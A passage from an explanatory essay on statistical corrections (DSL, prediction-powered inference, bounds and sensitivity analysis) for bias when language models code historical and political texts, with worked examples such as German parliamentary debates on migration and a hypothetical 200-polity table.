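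Suppose large polities really do have the trait more often, at 60% against 40%. With 25 hand codes per group, the corrected test would detect this gap about half the time. The model's uncorrected codes would show a gap of 52 points, and a test would detect it every time. But the same codes show a significant gap of 40 points when there is none, so a significant result from them doesn't show that the gap is real. An uncorrected analysis misses few differences partly because it counts every model label as a full observation.

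Correction can also make confidence intervals much wider. Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, reanalysed the tone of speeches about immigration in the US Congress, which a trained classifier had coded with about 65% accuracy. The standard error of the difference between the parties rose from 0.003 with the classifier's labels to 0.020 after the usual correction. The smaller standard error does not account for the classifier's bias, which had exaggerated the difference between the parties.

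The best remedy is more hand coding. With 1,000 hand codes and no model, Baumann and colleagues reached a wrong conclusion in about 20% of cases, less often than with any method that used a model. But their datasets contained at most 10,000 texts, so 1,000 hand codes covered at least a tenth of each. A model can help more when an archive has millions of pages.

Researchers can work out in advance how many hand codes they need, using formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). The paper warns that treating predictions as hand codes makes a study look stronger than it is. In a large dataset with the polities' error rates, researchers would need about 53 hand codes per group to detect a real gap of 20 points four times out of five with the model's help, and about 94 without it.

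Estimates from the uncorrected labels of recent models can nevertheless be closer to the truth than corrected estimates. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to code types of protest event in 4,271 American reports, then related the types to year and region. The table gives the typical error of the coefficients, in percentage points, when the models assign a probability to each category.

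| Model | Uncorrected | Corrected with 450 hand codes (DSL) | 450 hand codes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 3.8 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.2 |

Here the models' bias was smaller than the random error that the correction introduced. But for opinions in news sentences, the correction reduced Qwen's error from 16.8 points to 11.3. A researcher needs hand codes to tell which case applies to her data. Adding more texts doesn't reduce the uncorrected bias, but adding more hand codes does reduce the error of the corrected estimate.

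### Migration in German parliamentary debates

Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, applied DSL to parliamentary records from 1867 to 2025. They collected about 63,000 sentences that mention migrants, along with the surrounding sentences. Student assistants coded 2,184 of the sentences that mention migrants for solidarity or anti-solidarity (opposition to solidarity), and for the reason behind it. For example, solidarity is group-based when the speaker appeals to shared membership of a community, and compassionate when the speaker appeals to need.

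The best models agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, but their errors were systematic. Models chose "none" too often, especially in nineteenth-century speeches. They recognised compassionate solidarity in about 40% of cases, compared with 66% for people, and often labelled it group-based. In a clear case of differential error, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.3-70B also overstated the hostility of Green and Left speakers, mainly because they attributed to speakers the anti-migrant views those speakers were criticising. Combining three models by majority vote barely helped, because all three models were wrong in two thirds of its mistakes.

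To test the correction, Kostikova and colleagues kept about 20% of the hand codes, hid the rest and tried to recover the share of each category in each decade. They repeated this 300 times. The typical error fell from 0.086 with the three models' combined labels to 0.040 with DSL for the detailed categories, and from 0.077 to 0.042 for the broad ones.

The test compared DSL with the uncorrected models but not with the retained hand codes alone, so it can't show how much the models contributed. Keeping 20% of the hand codes leaves about 31 per decade. For a category with a 10% share, an estimate from those codes alone would typically be off by about 5 percentage points, so the hand codes may account for much of the improvement.

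In the full analysis, the researchers used all 2,184 hand codes and set π for each decade to the share of that decade's passages that people had coded. This is valid if the coded passages were chosen at random within each decade. Solidarity outweighed anti-solidarity for most of the period and peaked after the Second World War, but anti-solidarity has risen sharply since 2015. When Kostikova and colleagues checked the models' anti-solidarity labels from 2015 onward against the hand-coded passages, 11% were clearly wrong, which is too few to produce the rise by themselves.

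The researchers did not rely on the corrected figures for every period. They left out 1930–1949 because the archive has only 109 passages from 1933 to 1949, and they declined to interpret an apparent shift in the 1890s, when the coders themselves agreed less. Comparisons between parties also rest on few hand-coded passages. For 1949–1957, only 111 of the 8,057 passages with a known party were hand-coded, so the correction for a small party may depend on a handful of speeches.

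### Noisy coders, adaptive samples and probabilities

All of these corrections move the estimate towards what the hand coders would have said, so they keep the coders' mistakes and any textbook theory the coders share with the model. For ratings such as V-Dem's, a correction replaces the model's slant with the experts' slant.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, correct for ordinary mistakes in two steps. Two people code the random sample, and an expert reviews a random part of it. The expert's decisions correct the two coders' labels, and the corrected labels then correct the model's. In simulations and a test on Wikipedia comments, this lowered the error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the cases the expert had reviewed. The expert must also review some cases on which the two coders agree, because a mistake they share, such as a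 textbook assumption both make, would otherwise go undetected.

Nakamura's method compares several coders instead of relying on an expert, but it assumes that their mistakes don't depend on the content of the text or on the right answer. Coders who write "present" whenever a polity is large violate this assumption.

Researchers can also stop hand coding as soon as the estimate is precise enough. Ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow if researchers check the results repeatedly and stop when they look good. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) construct intervals that remain valid whenever the researcher stops. The model's outputs and earlier hand codes determine which cases people check next, and every case always has a minimum chance of selection. On a dataset of people's preferences between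 chatbots, the method needed about 870 hand codes for an interval 0.10 wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. It estimates only an average, so a historian who wanted a regression would need another method.

Wang and Li's method is easier to adopt. They keep the model's probability for every category, for example 0.55 for a rally and 0.45 for a demonstration, instead of only the most likely category. With a PPI-style correction, this reduced the error by 3% to 21% across nine combinations of model and dataset. With DSL, which already learns from the hand codes how to adjust the model's labels, it reduced the error by only 0.6% to 4%. Without any correction, probabilities did better than single labels in only five of the nine combinations.

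### Cases that nobody can hand-code

The specialists who corrected the 200-polity table had better sources than the model. In the original example, no surviving source settles how to code 40 of the polities in each group, so the specialists can't code them either. For these polities π, the probability of being hand-coded, is zero, and the proof that the correction works no longer applies. The model also relied entirely on the theory to code them.

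If the researcher goes ahead anyway, the correction can make matters worse. Suppose she draws her sample from the 60 documented polities in each group, where every model code is right. Every sampled error is then zero, so the correction leaves the shares at 70% and 30% and adds nothing to the standard error. She would report a false gap of 40 points as bias-corrected and very precise.

She could instead limit her claim to documented polities, 50% of which have the trait in each group. That estimate is sound, but documented polities may differ from undocumented ones, as they did in the moralizing gods dispute.

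To describe all the polities, she can report bounds by coding every undocumented polity one way and then the other. For both groups, the bounds are 30% and 70%. The range for a share is as wide as the proportion of undocumented cases, so it would be 61 points wide in the moralizing gods data.

Sensitivity analysis shows which assumptions about the undocumented cases would change the conclusion. Of the 200 polities, 40% of the large ones and 40% of the small ones are undocumented, and the documented polities show no gap between large and small. The gap across all 200 is therefore 0.4 times the gap among the undocumented polities.

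| Undocumented large polities with the trait | Undocumented small polities with the trait | Gap across all polities |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | 40% | 8 points |
| 75% | 25% | 20 points |
| 100% | 0% | 40 points |

The last row shows what the model assumed. In a table of 200 polities, a gap becomes statistically significant at about 14 points. To produce a gap that large, the undocumented large polities would need to have the trait at least 35 points more often than the undocumented small ones, although the documented polities show no difference. Readers can judge whether that is plausible. Beheim and colleagues did something similar when they changed the dates at which moralizing gods first appeared.

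*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes using several imperfect measurements in place of hand codes. Such methods generally depend on how the measurements' errors are related. For an undocumented polity, excavated barracks or weapons would therefore be a more useful second measurement than another language model's coding.

Some cases are undocumented only because nobody has looked hard enough. A project could draw a random sample of the undocumented polities and pay specialists to search unpublished excavation reports or local archives for evidence about them. If the search settles half of the sampled cases, whatever their true value, the project can estimate how common the trait is among all the polities that such a search would settle. The range for each group then narrows from 40 points to about 20, plus sampling error.
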